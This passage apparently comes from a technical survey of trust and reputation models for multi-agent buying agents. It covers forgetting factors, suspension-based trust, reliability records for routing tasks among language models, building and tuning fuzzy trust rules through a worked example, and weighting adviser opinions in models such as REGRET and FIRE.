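The buyer can also use similarity to guard against a known fraud, in which a seller completes many small sales honestly and then cheats on a large one. If the buyer counts only contracts that resemble the one on offer, a hundred honest phone sales do not make a seller trustworthy with a car. This leaves less evidence to judge by, and North's ten dealings might shrink to two or three. Ramchurn and colleagues also use trust to guide negotiation, but they left simulations to future work, so the paper has no measurements of how well the model predicts.

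### Separate counts in a limited window

Griffiths and colleagues base their separate scores for success, cost, quality and timeliness on whether or not the dealing met the buyer's expectation.

If two of North's three bad deliveries were late and the third never arrived, then nine of its ten deliveries succeeded and seven were on time. On the scale from −1 to 1, North scores 0.8 for success and 0.4 for timeliness. A buyer that orders well in advance could reasonably use North, although its combined score of 0.4 looks mediocre. But the yes-or-no question doesn't record the size of each failure, and the fuzzy rules that later process the score cannot recover it.

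The buyer keeps these results in a window. When it is full, each new result replaces the oldest. The buyer also deletes results after a fixed time, which Griffiths and colleagues call the purge lag. North's score now depends on the order of its dealings. If the window holds only the last five results, North scores −0.2 when its three failures came last and 1 when they came first.

Griffiths and colleagues tested the purge lag with one simulated peer that chose partners from 50 others. For the first 100 interactions, it chose at random to gain experience, excluding only partners it had come to distrust highly. At interaction 200, the experimenters changed the reliability of some partners. A short lag gave the lowest failure rate. Long lags eventually did about as well, but took much longer to settle after the initial phase and after the change. With a very short lag, the peer failed about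 as often as when it ignored trust and relied on advertised cost and quality.

This is probably because a hundred random choices among 50 partners give only about two dealings with each, so if the peer deletes these quickly, it rarely has enough evidence about any partner and keeps falling back on default values. The best lag therefore depends on how often the buyer meets the same provider. A buyer that orders from North once a month needs a longer lag than a program that calls a web service every second. These were initial results from one peer, so they support the general pattern better than any particular setting.

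### Fast forgetting and steady estimates

A window drops a result all at once. An agent can instead let results fade gradually by multiplying the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor $\gamma$ at each new dealing. If the provider's behaviour stays the same, the weighted average is as precise as a plain average of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ dealings. The table shows the effect for a provider that succeeds 70% of the time.

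| Factor $\gamma$ | As precise as a plain average of | Typical error | Dealings until old evidence loses half its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 dealings | 0.26 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 9 dealings | 0.15 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 19 dealings | 0.11 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 199 dealings | 0.03 | 69 |

No row combines a fast response to change with an accurate estimate. With a factor of 0.5, the buyer notices a change almost immediately, but its estimate of a steady provider can easily be anywhere between 0.44 and 0.96. A factor of 0.99 makes the estimate accurate, but lets a provider that turns bad exploit its old record for dozens of sales.

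AFRAS corresponds to the first row when remembrance is at its maximum of 1, and forgets faster when remembrance is lower. That works for merchants that vary by three or four points, as in its first tests, but works badly for a provider like North, whose results are either good or bad. Each failure would contradict the buyer's expectation and cut remembrance, so the buyer would have the shortest memory of the providers whose average is hardest to estimate.

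Multiplying both counts by $\gamma$ before each new result adds forgetting to the Beta estimate too. With a factor of 0.9, North's estimate is 0.58 if the three failures among its ten results came last and 0.77 if they came first. Given the earlier threshold of 0.6 for a profitable order, the buyer would order from North only if the failures came first.

The forgetful estimate also never becomes certain. With a factor of 0.9, the sum of the two counts approaches 10, however many years the buyer deals with North. This is sensible if providers change, since old evidence is then less relevant to their current behavior.

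### Suspending a provider after a failure

An agent can combine a slow record with a fast warning instead of choosing a single speed. Aref and Tran's *Using Fuzzy Logic and Q-Learning for Trust Modeling in Multi-agent Systems* does this with an update adapted from Q-learning, in which a program learns the value of its actions from the rewards that follow. Trust $T$ starts at 0 and stays between −1 and 1. A satisfactory transaction raises it by $0.1(1-|T|)$, and an unsatisfactory one lowers it by $0.3(1-|T|)$. The buyer considers a provider trustworthy above 0.5 and avoids it below −0.5.

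A new provider needs seven satisfactory dealings in a row for its trust to pass 0.5. If North's seven good dealings came first, its trust would reach 0.52, and the three failures would then bring it down to −0.05. If the failures came first, the first two would put its trust at −0.51 and the buyer would stop dealing with it. North would then never get to make the seven good deliveries, so its score could not recover.

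The factor $1-|T|$ also makes every change small when trust is already close to 1. A provider that has reached 0.95, after 29 satisfactory dealings, loses only 0.015 at its first failure, and it would take nine consecutive failures to bring it below 0.5. The heavier penalty for failure thus gives little protection against a provider that builds up a good record and then exploits it. Aref (2018), in *Trust Evaluation and Establishment for Multi-Agent Systems*, calls this slow reaction to change a well-known problem of trust models that learn from rewards.

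Suspension is meant to solve this problem. After any unsatisfactory deal, the buyer stops using the provider for a period that grows with the deal's importance. The remaining time falls by one at each step, and further failures add to it. An otherwise good provider loses a few orders after an accidental failure, while one that has really changed is soon suspended again. Suspension also gives the buyer time to hear about other agents' experiences.

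Aref's later version is supposed to base the length of the suspension on the harm done, but it multiplies a basic interval by the difference between the buyer's gain from the failed deal and the lowest possible gain. As printed, this formula gives longer suspensions for less harm. If gains run from −10 to 10, the worst result, −10, leads to no suspension, while a mild loss of −1 leads to a suspension of nine intervals.

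A set of fuzzy rules combines trust and suspension with a third figure, the buyer's average recent gain from the provider. This figure is needed because the trust update depends only on whether a deal was satisfactory, so a provider that earns the buyer 1 per deal gains trust as fast as one that earns it 9. The buyer discounts each past gain by its age before averaging. The average for a provider that always earned the buyer 8 therefore drops to about 1 after 20 steps without a deal, and losses from a bad provider fade in the same way.

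Aref and Tran compared their model with FIRE in a simulation of 100 evaluating agents and 10 providers, of which two were good, three ordinary, three bad and two unpredictable. All advisers were honest. Agents using either model earned about the same when providers did not change their behaviour, but those using Aref and Tran's model earned consistently more when providers could change their behaviour, leave or join.

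They credit the gain to the fuzzy rules and a separate rule for unknown providers, which selects the second-highest bidder to encourage honest bids. But they did not run the model without one or the other, or without suspension, so the experiment supports the combination without showing which part produced the gain. A plain score with suspension might have done as well.

### Reliability records for language models

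Agents built on language models face the same choice of memory length, and their skill also varies sharply with the task. *Σ-Mem*, from July 2026, tested three small models on 2,963 tasks. The table gives the percentage each model answered correctly.

| Model | School mathematics | Questions about a text | Programming | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 81.0 | 12.8 | 25.9 | 40.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 61.9 | 83.7 | 8.1 | 51.8 |
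| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.0 | 50.9 | 17.7 | 46.9 |

Phi-4-mini has the best overall score, but it is the worst of the three at both mathematics and programming. A buyer that keeps one trust value per provider would send all its work to Phi-4-mini.

*Σ-Mem* keeps a record for each model that depends on the task. A language model first converts the question into a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow of length 1. Questions that need similar skills should give arrows that point in similar directions. If $\phi$ is the arrow as a column of numbers, the record is a square table $M$ with the update

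$$M_{\text{new}} = \gamma M + \eta\, c\, \phi\phi^{\top}.$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, $\gamma$ is the forgetting factor, and $\eta$ sets the step size. To judge a model on a new question, the system computes $\phi^{\top}M\phi$ with the new question's arrow. A past result counts fully if its question has the same arrow, not at all if the two arrows are at right angles, and partly if the angle is in between. This weighting does the same job as the similarity filter of Ramchurn and colleagues, but without a sharp cutoff between relevant and irrelevant cases.

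Apart from the fading of old evidence, one result can change a score by at most $\eta$. For a model of constant skill, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $\sqrt{(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)}$, which is the square root of the number of dealings in the earlier table. A longer memory is therefore always better while skill stays the same, but it slows adaptation when skill drifts, as *Σ-Mem* also notes.

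The experiments included a simple baseline, a Beta reputation with a forgetting factor of 0.9 and one estimate per model for all kinds of task. On 2,685 new tasks, choosing the model with the highest Beta estimate gave the right answer 51.4% of the time. Choosing by the task-dependent record alone gave the right answer between 64.6% and 77.4% of the time, depending on which language model produced the arrows. Even always using Gemma would have scored 55.7%. The Beta estimates effectively drew on only about 19 results from mixed tasks, so short runs of luck and changes of subject kept changing which model ranked highest.

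The experimenters then simulated a change in reliability. They swapped the answers of the usually strongest model and another model in a chosen share of the cases where the first was right and the second was wrong. When they swapped 90%, one model became the best at almost everything. A single number per provider is enough in that case, so the Beta reputation scored 75.2%, about level with the task-dependent record.

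When they swapped half, the task-dependent record alone scored only between 56.2% and 57.9%. The strongest language model judge scored 68.9% without any memory, but 66.0% when it also used the reliability records. An agent that can inspect the goods before accepting them should therefore give the provider's record less weight when that record is mixed.

After each task, these systems also learned whether every model had been right, including those they had not chosen. The buyer learns only about the provider it used, so if it stops ordering from North, it can't tell from its own records whether North has improved.

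## Building the fuzzy rules that turn evidence into a trust value

The buyer has no past dealings with South to score, so its first evidence is a rating of 0.7 from adviser A, whose credibility with the buyer is 0.6. A fuzzy inference system can turn these two numbers into one trust value in five steps: choose the inputs, define the membership functions, write the rules, combine their results, and defuzzify.

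### One adviser's report, step by step

The inputs should cover anything that would change the owner's mind about a report. Schmidt and colleagues use three: the adviser's opinion of the provider, the adviser's credibility, and a weight based on how many past dealings the opinion draws on. Their agent first computes the opinion by averaging the adviser's records, weighted by age. Adviser A gave the buyer only a rating, so this example uses only the first two inputs.

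Each input has the labels low, medium and high, with triangular membership functions that peak at 0, 0.5 and 1. Each triangle falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring peak. For a value $x$ between 0.5 and 1, this gives

$$\mu_{\text{medium}}(x) = 2(1-x), \qquad \mu_{\text{high}}(x) = 2x-1.$$

A's opinion of 0.7 is therefore medium to degree 0.6 and high to degree 0.4. Its credibility of 0.6 is medium to degree 0.8 and high to degree 0.2.

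The owner then writes the rules. In this example, trust is high if both inputs are high, and medium for the other combinations of medium and high. A complete set would need five more rules for low inputs, but none would apply here. The strength of each rule is the smaller of the degrees to which its two conditions hold.

| Opinion | Credibility | Trust | Rule applies to degree |
|---|---|---|---|
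| high (0.4) | high (0.2) | high | 0.2 |
| high (0.4) | medium (0.8) | medium | 0.4 |
| medium (0.6) | high (0.2) | medium | 0.2 |
| medium (0.6) | medium (0.8) | medium | 0.6 |

Three rules lead to medium trust, and the system keeps the largest of their degrees, 0.6. High trust has degree 0.2. The trust value has the same three triangles as the inputs, so the system cuts off the medium triangle at 0.6 and the high triangle at 0.2. It then overlays them and keeps the upper outline, $\mu(y)$. The outline rises to 0.6 at a trust value of 0.3, stays level until 0.7, drops to 0.2 at 0.9, and stays there until 1.

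The usual way to defuzzify is to take the centroid, the point where the shape would balance if someone cut it out of cardboard:

$$y^* = \frac{\int y\,\mu(y)\,dy}{\int \mu(y)\,dy} = \frac{0.2197}{0.43} = 0.51.$$

A simpler method skips the shapes. It replaces "medium" with 0.5 and "high" with 1, and averages these outputs over the four rules, weighted by the degree to which each applies:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1 + (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6) \times 0.5}{0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6} = \frac{0.8}{1.4} = 0.57.$$

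Both calculations use the same evidence and rules. The centroid is lower mainly because the medium triangle is twice as wide as the high one and covers most of it. The rule for high trust adds only 0.01 to an area of 0.42, so it hardly moves the centroid. In the weighted average, the same rule has a seventh of the total weight and moves the result towards 1.

Other choices that seem equally minor also change the result. If the owner multiplies the two degrees in each rule instead of taking the smaller one, the weighted average becomes 0.54. If the system first merges the three rules for medium trust into one with degree 0.6, the average becomes 0.63. The mean of maxima method, which takes the middle of the highest part of the outline, gives 0.50 and ignores the rule for high trust. An owner who sets the threshold for an order at 0.55 would therefore accept or reject South on the same report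 depending on which calculation the system uses.

The buyer can compare these values only with other outputs of the same system. For example, the buyer cannot compare South's 0.51 with North's Beta estimate of 0.667, because the Beta estimate is a probability.

### Mamdani, Larsen, singleton and Takagi-Sugeno-Kang systems

The centroid calculation above is a Mamdani-Assilian system, which Griffiths and colleagues also use. A Larsen system differs only in shrinking each output triangle in proportion to its degree instead of cutting off the top. This gives 0.52 for A's report. The weighted average of fixed numbers is a singleton system.

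In a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang system, each rule ends in a formula that contains the inputs. For example, an owner might write these three rules:

- If credibility is high, trust equals the opinion.
- If credibility is medium, trust lies halfway between the opinion and 0.5.
- If credibility is low, trust is 0.5.

For A's report, the first rule gives 0.7 with weight 0.2 and the second gives 0.6 with weight 0.8, so the result is 0.62. This is higher than the other results because under these rules a good report from a moderately credible adviser raises trust noticeably.

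With these triangles, the three rules reduce exactly to $0.5 + c\,(o-0.5)$, where $o$ is the opinion and $c$ the credibility, so an owner who wants that policy can program the formula directly. Fuzzy rules are worth using only when the owner wants a policy that a short formula can't express, such as ignoring praise from advisers below a certain level of credibility while still counting their complaints.

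| Method | Each rule ends in | Result for A's report | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamdani-Assilian | A label, with its curve cut off | 0.51 | Slow with many rules |
| Larsen | A label, with its curve scaled down | 0.52 | Slow with many rules |
| Singleton | A fixed number | 0.57 | Same conclusion across a rule's whole range |
| Takagi-Sugeno-Kang | A formula | 0.62 (different rules) | Owner must supply the formulas |

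Mamdani and Larsen systems are slow because they have to compute the height of each output curve at many points before finding the centroid. Takagi-Sugeno-Kang and singleton systems need only one number per rule. Schmidt and colleagues measured the difference with a Java library. They simulated a choice among 15 providers with an average of 70 opinions on each, so every system processed 1,050 opinions. All four systems finished in less than a second with three rules, but with 30 rules the Takagi-Sugeno-Kang system was about 16 times as fast as the Mamdani and Larsen systems. The singleton system was the fastest in every test.

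Schmidt and colleagues nevertheless left singletons out of their recommendations because they expected coarser results. The test does not support this objection, since it measured speed, not accuracy. Although each rule in a singleton system has a fixed conclusion, the system's output moves gradually between 0.5 and 1 as the degrees of the rules change.

They give the agent a table for choosing among the remaining methods while it works. The choice depends on whether the rule base is large or small, whether the agent has many or few opinions to process, and whether it is evaluating trust before a deal or reviewing the service afterwards. They recommend Takagi-Sugeno-Kang in only one of the eight cases, a trust evaluation with a large rule base and many opinions. In the other seven, they prefer Mamdani or Larsen because the owner can write the whole rule in words, whereas Takagi-Sugeno-Kang's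 formulas require data or extensive knowledge of the trade. Speed matters less in a review, since the deal is over and the agent runs the calculation only once.

An agent that follows this table may switch methods between two purchases, for instance because more advisers answered the second time. South's trust value could then change even though nobody has learned anything new about South, a risk that the speed test could not reveal. The agent should at least use one method for all the candidates in a comparison, and adjust its thresholds whenever it switches methods.

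### How rules multiply

The test system of Schmidt and colleagues had two inputs with three fuzzy sets each and a third with six. Writing a rule for every combination would take 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 rules. A fourth input with three sets would raise this to 162, and a fifth to 486. The owner has to think about each rule, and many describe situations the owner has never met.

One way to write fewer rules is to leave some inputs out of a rule. "IF credibility is low THEN trust is medium" covers 18 of the 54 combinations if credibility has three sets. Another way is to give each rule only one input. Griffiths and colleagues use seven rules, one for each label from "negative big" to "positive big", and apply the same seven to a provider's scores for success, cost, quality and timeliness. Covering every combination of the four scores would take 2,401 rules.

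In the worked example, a provider has a success score of 0.25. This fits both "positive small", which leads to untrust, and "positive medium", which leads to trust or untrust. The cut-off curves together have a centroid of 0.22. The system then adds the curves for the other three scores to the same outline. No rule can depend on a combination of scores, such as high cost with poor quality. The outline also keeps only the highest curve at each point, so three good scores that produce the same curve have no more effect than one.

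A third option is to divide the system into modules. Meziane and Nefti, in *Evaluating E-Commerce Trust Using Fuzzy Logic*, rate online shops as low or high on twelve items that a program can look for on a website, such as a postal address, a privacy statement and a warranty. One group of items also influences the rating of another, which adds an input with three labels, so a single rule base would need $2^{12} \times 3 = 12{,}288$ combinations. They instead sort the items into four modules with 8, 8, 8 and 24 combinations, and a fifth module with 81 combinations merges the four results, for a total of 129.

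Modules lose detail. An owner may think that a missing warranty matters more when a shop also delivers late, but Meziane and Nefti put the warranty in one module and delivery in another. The final module receives only a label for the shop's policies and a label for its order fulfilment, so its rules cannot distinguish a problem with the warranty from a problem with the privacy statement.

### Where rules and boundaries come from

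Schmidt and colleagues expect each owner to supply the rules, while Griffiths and colleagues leave them to the system's developer. Meziane and Nefti took theirs from experts and validated them with an online questionnaire. Rules written by the owner are the most likely to reflect what that owner wants. Expert rules save effort, but they reflect the experts' attitude to risk.

Rules can also come from records. A common procedure, named after Li-Xin Wang and Jerry Mendel, turns every past case into a rule. Suppose an adviser with a credibility of 0.6 rated a provider 0.7, and the provider later performed at 0.9 (illustrative numbers). The best-fitting labels are medium for the opinion, medium for the credibility and high for the result, so the case yields the rule "IF opinion is medium AND credibility is medium THEN trust is high". The rule's strength is the product of the degrees to which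 the three values fit their labels, 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.38. If two rules have the same conditions but different conclusions, the procedure keeps the stronger one, so one unusual but clear-cut case can override many ordinary ones.

Questions about the boundaries of the sets are harder to answer, because few people can say to what degree a parcel is late. *Building Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Membership Function* (2025) describes a method that uses playing cards. The owner first identifies the values that fully fit the label, then puts cards between neighbouring values to show how much they differ.

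Suppose the delays are 0, 12, 24 and 48 hours, where 0 is not late at all and 48 is fully late. The owner might put one card between 0 and 12 hours, three between 12 and 24, and one between 24 and 48. If each gap counts as its number of cards plus one, the gaps are 2, 4 and 2 out of 8, and the degrees of lateness are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. For this owner, lateness rises most between 12 and 24 hours, which a straight line from 0 to 48 hours would miss. An owner who is unsure can answer "three to five cards" for the second gap. The degree for 24 hours then lies between 0.75 and 0.8, and the result is an interval type-2 set whose width comes from the owner's doubt.

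Boundaries from one market may not suit another. Song and Barber warn that membership functions can vary with the context and contain biases. A definition of "high credibility" designed for a network of long-standing business partners may exclude almost every adviser in a market where most agents are new.

### Tuning the sets and rules with data

Once an agent has records of what providers delivered, a program can adjust the fuzzy system to fit those records. Neuro-fuzzy methods do this by treating the system like a neural network and changing its parameters slightly after each error.

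The singleton system with multiplied degrees rated A's report at 0.54. If a provider with the same two inputs then performed at 0.8 (again illustrative), that rating would be 0.26 too low. The program would raise each rule's output in proportion to the rule's share in the answer. With a correction rate of 0.5, the output of the "medium, medium" rule, which had a degree of 0.48, would go up by 0.5 × 0.26 × 0.48 = 0.062. The outputs of the other two rules for medium trust, with degrees of 0.32 and 0.12, would go up by 0.042 and 0.016. The system would then rate the same report at 0.59.

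After this one step, the three rules that all led to "medium" trust have outputs of 0.562, 0.542 and 0.516. These outputs fit better, but the single label "medium" no longer describes all three.

A full neuro-fuzzy system, such as Jyh-Shing Roger Jang's widely used ANFIS design, also adjusts the centres and widths of the input sets, so it has many numbers to learn. *Multimodal Fusion for Trust Assessment in Lower-Limb Rehabilitation* used ANFIS to estimate people's trust during physical rehabilitation from brain recordings and questionnaires. Its model is deliberately small, with two inputs, two bell-shaped sets for each input, and four rules that end in linear formulas. It still has 20 adjustable numbers, 8 in the sets and 12 in the formulas, and the data came from only 21 people.

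With 20 numbers to adjust, a model can fit 21 cases almost perfectly without learning anything general. The designers therefore trained it repeatedly on 20 people and tested it on the one left out. The typical error on the behavioural trust score was 1.17 points, and the model explained 78% of the variation, which is respectable for this kind of test. However, an agent tuning 54 rules will need data from far more than a few dozen interactions.

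Evolutionary methods generate many candidate systems, measure the error of each, and use the best ones to produce the next generation, so they need no formula for the direction of the correction. Semenova, Voitsekhovska and colleagues (2026) tuned a trust model for networked medical devices this way in *Optimized Fuzzy Secure Scheme for Trust Assessment in IoMT*. Their Mamdani-type model takes four inputs from a device's network traffic: the time between packets, the length of a connection, the amount of data sent, and the number of connection requests. Each input has three bell-shaped sets, and the trust score has five.

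They describe 12 rules, although their formulas are written for 16, and either number is a small part of the 81 possible combinations. Each candidate system is a list of the centres and widths of all 17 curves, followed by the labels used in each rule.

A genetic algorithm combined parts of the better lists and changed some entries at random. Particle swarm optimisation moved each list towards its own best version so far and the best version of any list. Both methods searched for lists that reduced the average squared difference between the model's trust scores and the desired ones. The genetic algorithm settled after 86 rounds and the particle swarm after 310.

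Semenova and colleagues' own measurements contradict their conclusions that tuning made the model more accurate and that the particle swarm did best. The relevant measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen trustworthy case above a randomly chosen untrustworthy one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
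| Weighted sum, not fuzzy | 0.493 |
| Fuzzy, untuned | 0.490 |
| Fuzzy, tuned by genetic algorithm | 0.487 |
| Fuzzy, tuned by particle swarm | 0.475 |

None of the four could tell trustworthy cases from untrustworthy ones. The particle swarm's distance from the line for random guessing was taken as a sign of superiority, but its curve lies on the wrong side of that line. A search can reduce its own error and still produce a useless trust model, for instance if the target scores have little to do with which devices are attacking the network. Tuning needs a separate check on cases the search has not used, with a measure that reflects the decision the agent has to make.

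### Common faults and how to spot them

An owner can find many faults by running the system on a grid of inputs. With two inputs in steps of 0.1, this takes 121 runs, and a chart of the outputs will show any holes, plateaus and unexpected slopes.

If there is a gap between fuzzy sets, such as "medium" ending at 0.7 and "high" starting at 0.75, an opinion of 0.72 has no label and no rule applies. The centroid formula then divides zero by zero, and the program may stop or return a default that looks like a real trust value. Bell-shaped sets never quite reach zero, which makes the problem harder to notice. If two rules apply to degrees of only 0.01 and 0.001, a weighted average still produces a definite answer, with 91% of the weight on the first rule. A program should therefore report the highest degree to which any rule applies along with the trust value.

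*Contradictory rules.* If two people edit a rule base, the same conditions may lead to high trust in one rule and low trust in another. When both rules apply fully, the outline has a peak at each end and its centroid falls at 0.5, so the system reports medium trust, which neither person recommended. Two separate peaks in the outline are the clearest sign of a contradiction. A milder one appears on the chart as trust that falls while the evidence improves.

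The four rules from the worked example have a large flat region. If A's credibility stays at 0.6 while its opinion of South rises from 0.6 to 1, the centroid stays at 0.51. This is because the only rule for high trust takes the smaller of two membership degrees, and A's credibility holds that at 0.2 however high its opinion rises. With multiplied degrees and a weighted average, the same change in opinion would raise the result from 0.52 to 0.60.

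With these triangles, the output never reaches 0 or 1. If an adviser with a credibility of 1 gives South a rating of 1, high trust holds to degree 1, but the output is only 0.83, the centroid of a triangle that rises from 0.5 to a peak at 1. A buyer with a threshold of 0.85 would therefore never order from anyone. At the other end, the lowest possible output is 0.17. The owner can extend the outer triangles beyond the scale, so that "high" runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and its centroid is 1. But this also gives the high triangle more area in every other case, which raises the value for A's report from 0.51 to 0.63.

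An input that the owner meant to switch off can still affect the trust value. Griffiths and colleagues let an agent reduce the importance of a score by multiplying the score by a number between 0 and 1. If timeliness hardly matters, a score of 0.8 might shrink to 0.08. That fits the label "zero", whose rule leads to undistrust or untrust, so the score pulls an excellent provider towards the middle. Leaving the input out would avoid this.

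Meziane and Nefti tried their system on two real shops, one selling vintage clothes and the other computers, and their labels do not match their numbers. They state that a trust value of 0.75 counts as high, but they label the computer shop's 0.765 "Average" and the clothes shop's 0.62 "Low". The clothes shop has no warranty, and under the rules they print, its policies are "Average" to degree 0.8 and "Low" to degree 0.2, but their results table lists them as "High".

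Two simpler scores put the shops in the same order as the fuzzy method. The share of the twelve items present was 0.66 for the clothes shop and 0.83 for the computer shop, and a weighted version gave 0.60 and 0.79. With two shops and no record of how either treated its customers, the comparison cannot show that the fuzzy values are better.

### Are fuzzy rules easy to explain?

Many designers choose fuzzy rules because people can read them. Semenova and colleagues, for example, prefer them to neural networks partly for this reason. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a broad review, adds that fuzzy rules can cover a wider range of cases than exact ones without becoming as hard to read. It also warns that a rule with many conditions is difficult to interpret.

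A fuzzy system can be hard to understand even when each of its rules is readable. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) calls the interpretability of fuzzy models a myth in this respect, because an accurate model usually has many rules that interact in complicated ways, and some systems also weight the rules.

Even with only four rules, the owner could read every rule correctly and still mispredict how the trust value will change. If the owner asks why the buyer's trust in South is 0.51 after A's report, the rule with the highest degree gives a fair answer, which is that both the opinion and the credibility are mostly medium. But because of the flat region, even a perfect opinion from A would not raise the value, though anyone reading the rules would probably expect a better opinion to help.

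One remedy is to use only the rule that fits best. *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules* (2026) notes that fuzzy classifiers usually do this, and that a decision is harder to explain when it refers to several rules. This works well for sorting providers into a few classes, but it would bring back sharp boundaries in a trust value, which would jump from 0.5 to 1 as soon as the rule for high trust became the best fit.

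Tuning makes the rules even harder to explain, because the program changes the curves to reduce errors, whether or not the words keep their meaning. After tuning, "high credibility" might peak at 0.62. An owner who sees only the words will misunderstand the rule, and reading the curves takes the mathematical knowledge that fuzzy rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

Designers can limit the damage by restricting what the program may change. *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (2026), which deals with models of water treatment, names four properties to preserve. In their usual meaning, they require that:

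- every value belongs to some set (completeness);
- every set reaches degree 1 somewhere (normalisation);
- neighbouring sets are different enough to deserve different words (distinguishability);
- the degrees of each value add up to 1 (complementarity).

The triangles in the worked example have all four properties. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) reviews ways to enforce such properties. One method limits how far sets may overlap and requires them to cover the whole range throughout the search. Another uses an index to compare each tuned set with the original by position, shape and area. These restrictions keep the labels meaningful, but they also rule out some of the systems that would fit the data best, and they don't make it easier to follow how the rules interact.

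Most of the evidence on readability also comes from such formal measures, not from readers. *An Exploratory Study of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems Approach in Recommendation System* (2020) compared one large fuzzy system for career advice with a version split into four modules. On an interpretability index from 2017, the single system scored 0.0642 and the modular one 0.4932. Each module alone also scored 0.4932, so the index apparently does not lower the score for the work of tracing a result through four modules. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) found the same weakness elsewhere in the field. Some designers assumed their fuzzy models were interpretable without measuring it, and a method of drawing rules as a network had not yet been tested with users.

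One study suggests that people may welcome verbal explanations less than designers of fuzzy systems expect. Nunes, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Reputation Assessments*, showed 30 computer science students rankings of delivery companies. The rankings came from two non-fuzzy models, FIRE and TRAVOS, the second of which builds on the Beta estimate. Some rankings came with a table of scores, and others with sentences explaining why one company ranked above another. The students said how far they agreed with the ranking, then saw the companies' true characteristics and answered again. A good explanation should leave the second answer close to the first.

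The students rated the scores more transparent than the sentences (6.17 against 4.83 out of 7) and more trustworthy (5.73 against 3.70), but the scores did not measurably help them judge the companies better. On a seven-point scale, the answers shifted by 1.75 to 1.97 points with scores and by 1.80 to 1.81 with sentences, and the differences were not significant.

With TRAVOS, the sentences did sometimes reveal that the model relied heavily on other people's opinions. When students really disagreed with the ranking, 35% of their answers already showed disagreement at the first stage. One student also asked what a difference of 0.002 in reliability meant, which a sentence could explain but a table could not. Nunes and colleagues therefore suggest showing scores and reasons together. A fuzzy trust system would then give the owner the trust value, the rules that contributed most to it, and the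 smallest change in the evidence that would alter the decision.

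## Weighing the opinions of other agents

The buyer has three reports about South but has so far processed only A's. The advisers gave different ratings of 0.7, 0.45 and 0.9. The buyer must combine these into one estimate to compare with what it knows about North.

### From several reports to one estimate

In Schmidt and colleagues' design, an agent that knows too little about a provider asks other agents for their records. Each record covers one past dealing and contains a trust value, its range, the context and the time. The agent uses these records to compute an age-weighted opinion, which enters its fuzzy rules along with the adviser's credibility and a weight for the number of records.

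Suppose A has dealt with South twice and rated it 0.4 a year ago and 0.85 last week. If the older rating has half the weight of the newer one, A's opinion is (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.85)/1.5 = 0.7. The plain average would be 0.625.

The rules produce one trust value per adviser, and the agent takes the plain average of these values. If the agent has its own records, it combines them with that average, using one weight for its own data and another for the advisers'.

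A simpler method skips the rules and weights each rating by the adviser's credibility. The plain mean of South's three ratings is 0.683. The weighted mean is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.45 + 0.3 \times 0.9}{0.6 + 0.8 + 0.3} = \frac{1.05}{1.7} = 0.618.$$

If each rating is the share of dealings that went well, the buyer can compare the ratings with North's Beta estimate of 0.667. South comes out slightly ahead of North if the buyer uses the plain mean, but behind if it uses the weighted mean.

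Fuzzy rules can give an even lower figure. The three Takagi-Sugeno-Kang rules from the previous section move an opinion towards 0.5 when its adviser is less credible. They turn the three reports into 0.62, 0.46 and 0.62, with an average of 0.57. The methods differ because the weighted mean ignores an opinion from an adviser with a credibility of 0, while the rules change it to 0.5 and count it equally in the average. If one adviser with a credibility of 1 rates South 0.9, and nine advisers with a credibility of 0 also answer, the weighted mean is 0.9 but the rule-based average is 0.54. Moving the result somewhat towards 0.5 makes sense when there is little evidence, but adding advisers with no credibility shouldn't move it further. An owner who prefers the rules can set a minimum credibility and ignore reports from advisers below it.

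### Own experience against hearsay

The buyer could also ask the advisers about North, and would then have to decide how much weight to give their answers relative to its own ten dealings. In REGRET, Sabater gives the agent's own record a weight equal to the record's reliability, a number from 0 to 1, and gives the remaining weight to reputation. The reliability is the product of two factors. One grows with the number of dealings and reaches 1 at a set number, ten in Sabater's example. The other shrinks as the results become more varied.

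If the buyer scores North's seven good dealings as +1 and its three bad ones as −1, the average is 0.4 and the mean deviation from it is 0.84. The second factor is then only 0.16, so the advisers' opinions would get 84% of the weight. This is hard to defend, because ten mixed results are good evidence that North is inconsistent. FIRE halves the deviation before subtracting it from 1, which gives 0.58, but it also treats an inconsistent provider as if the buyer knew little about that provider.

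### Roles, witnesses and references

*An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) describes FIRE, which uses four sources of evidence so that an agent can still estimate a provider's trustworthiness when some are missing. One source is the agent's own dealings with the provider.

The second is a set of rules about roles, which the owner writes. In one example, the agent expects an ordinary seller to deliver slightly lower quality than agreed (−0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1), but this belief has an influence of only 0.3. In another, the agent expects complete honesty from a team-mate, and the belief has an influence of 1.

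Witnesses are the third source. The agent asks the acquaintances most likely to know the provider. Those that have dealt with the provider return their ratings, and the others name acquaintances of their own. The owner limits the number of acquaintances at each step and the length of the chain. With two acquaintances per step and three steps, the agent contacts at most 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 others. Longer chains take more time and tend to reach witnesses whose experience is less relevant.

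The provider supplies the fourth source, certified references. After each deal it asks the customer for a digitally signed rating, keeps the best ones, and shows them to prospective customers. The signature prevents the provider from altering ratings, but it can still choose which ones to show. North could show seven perfect references and leave out its three failures, and a provider that had failed 95 of 100 customers could still show five good references. Huynh and colleagues accept that references probably overstate how well a provider will perform.

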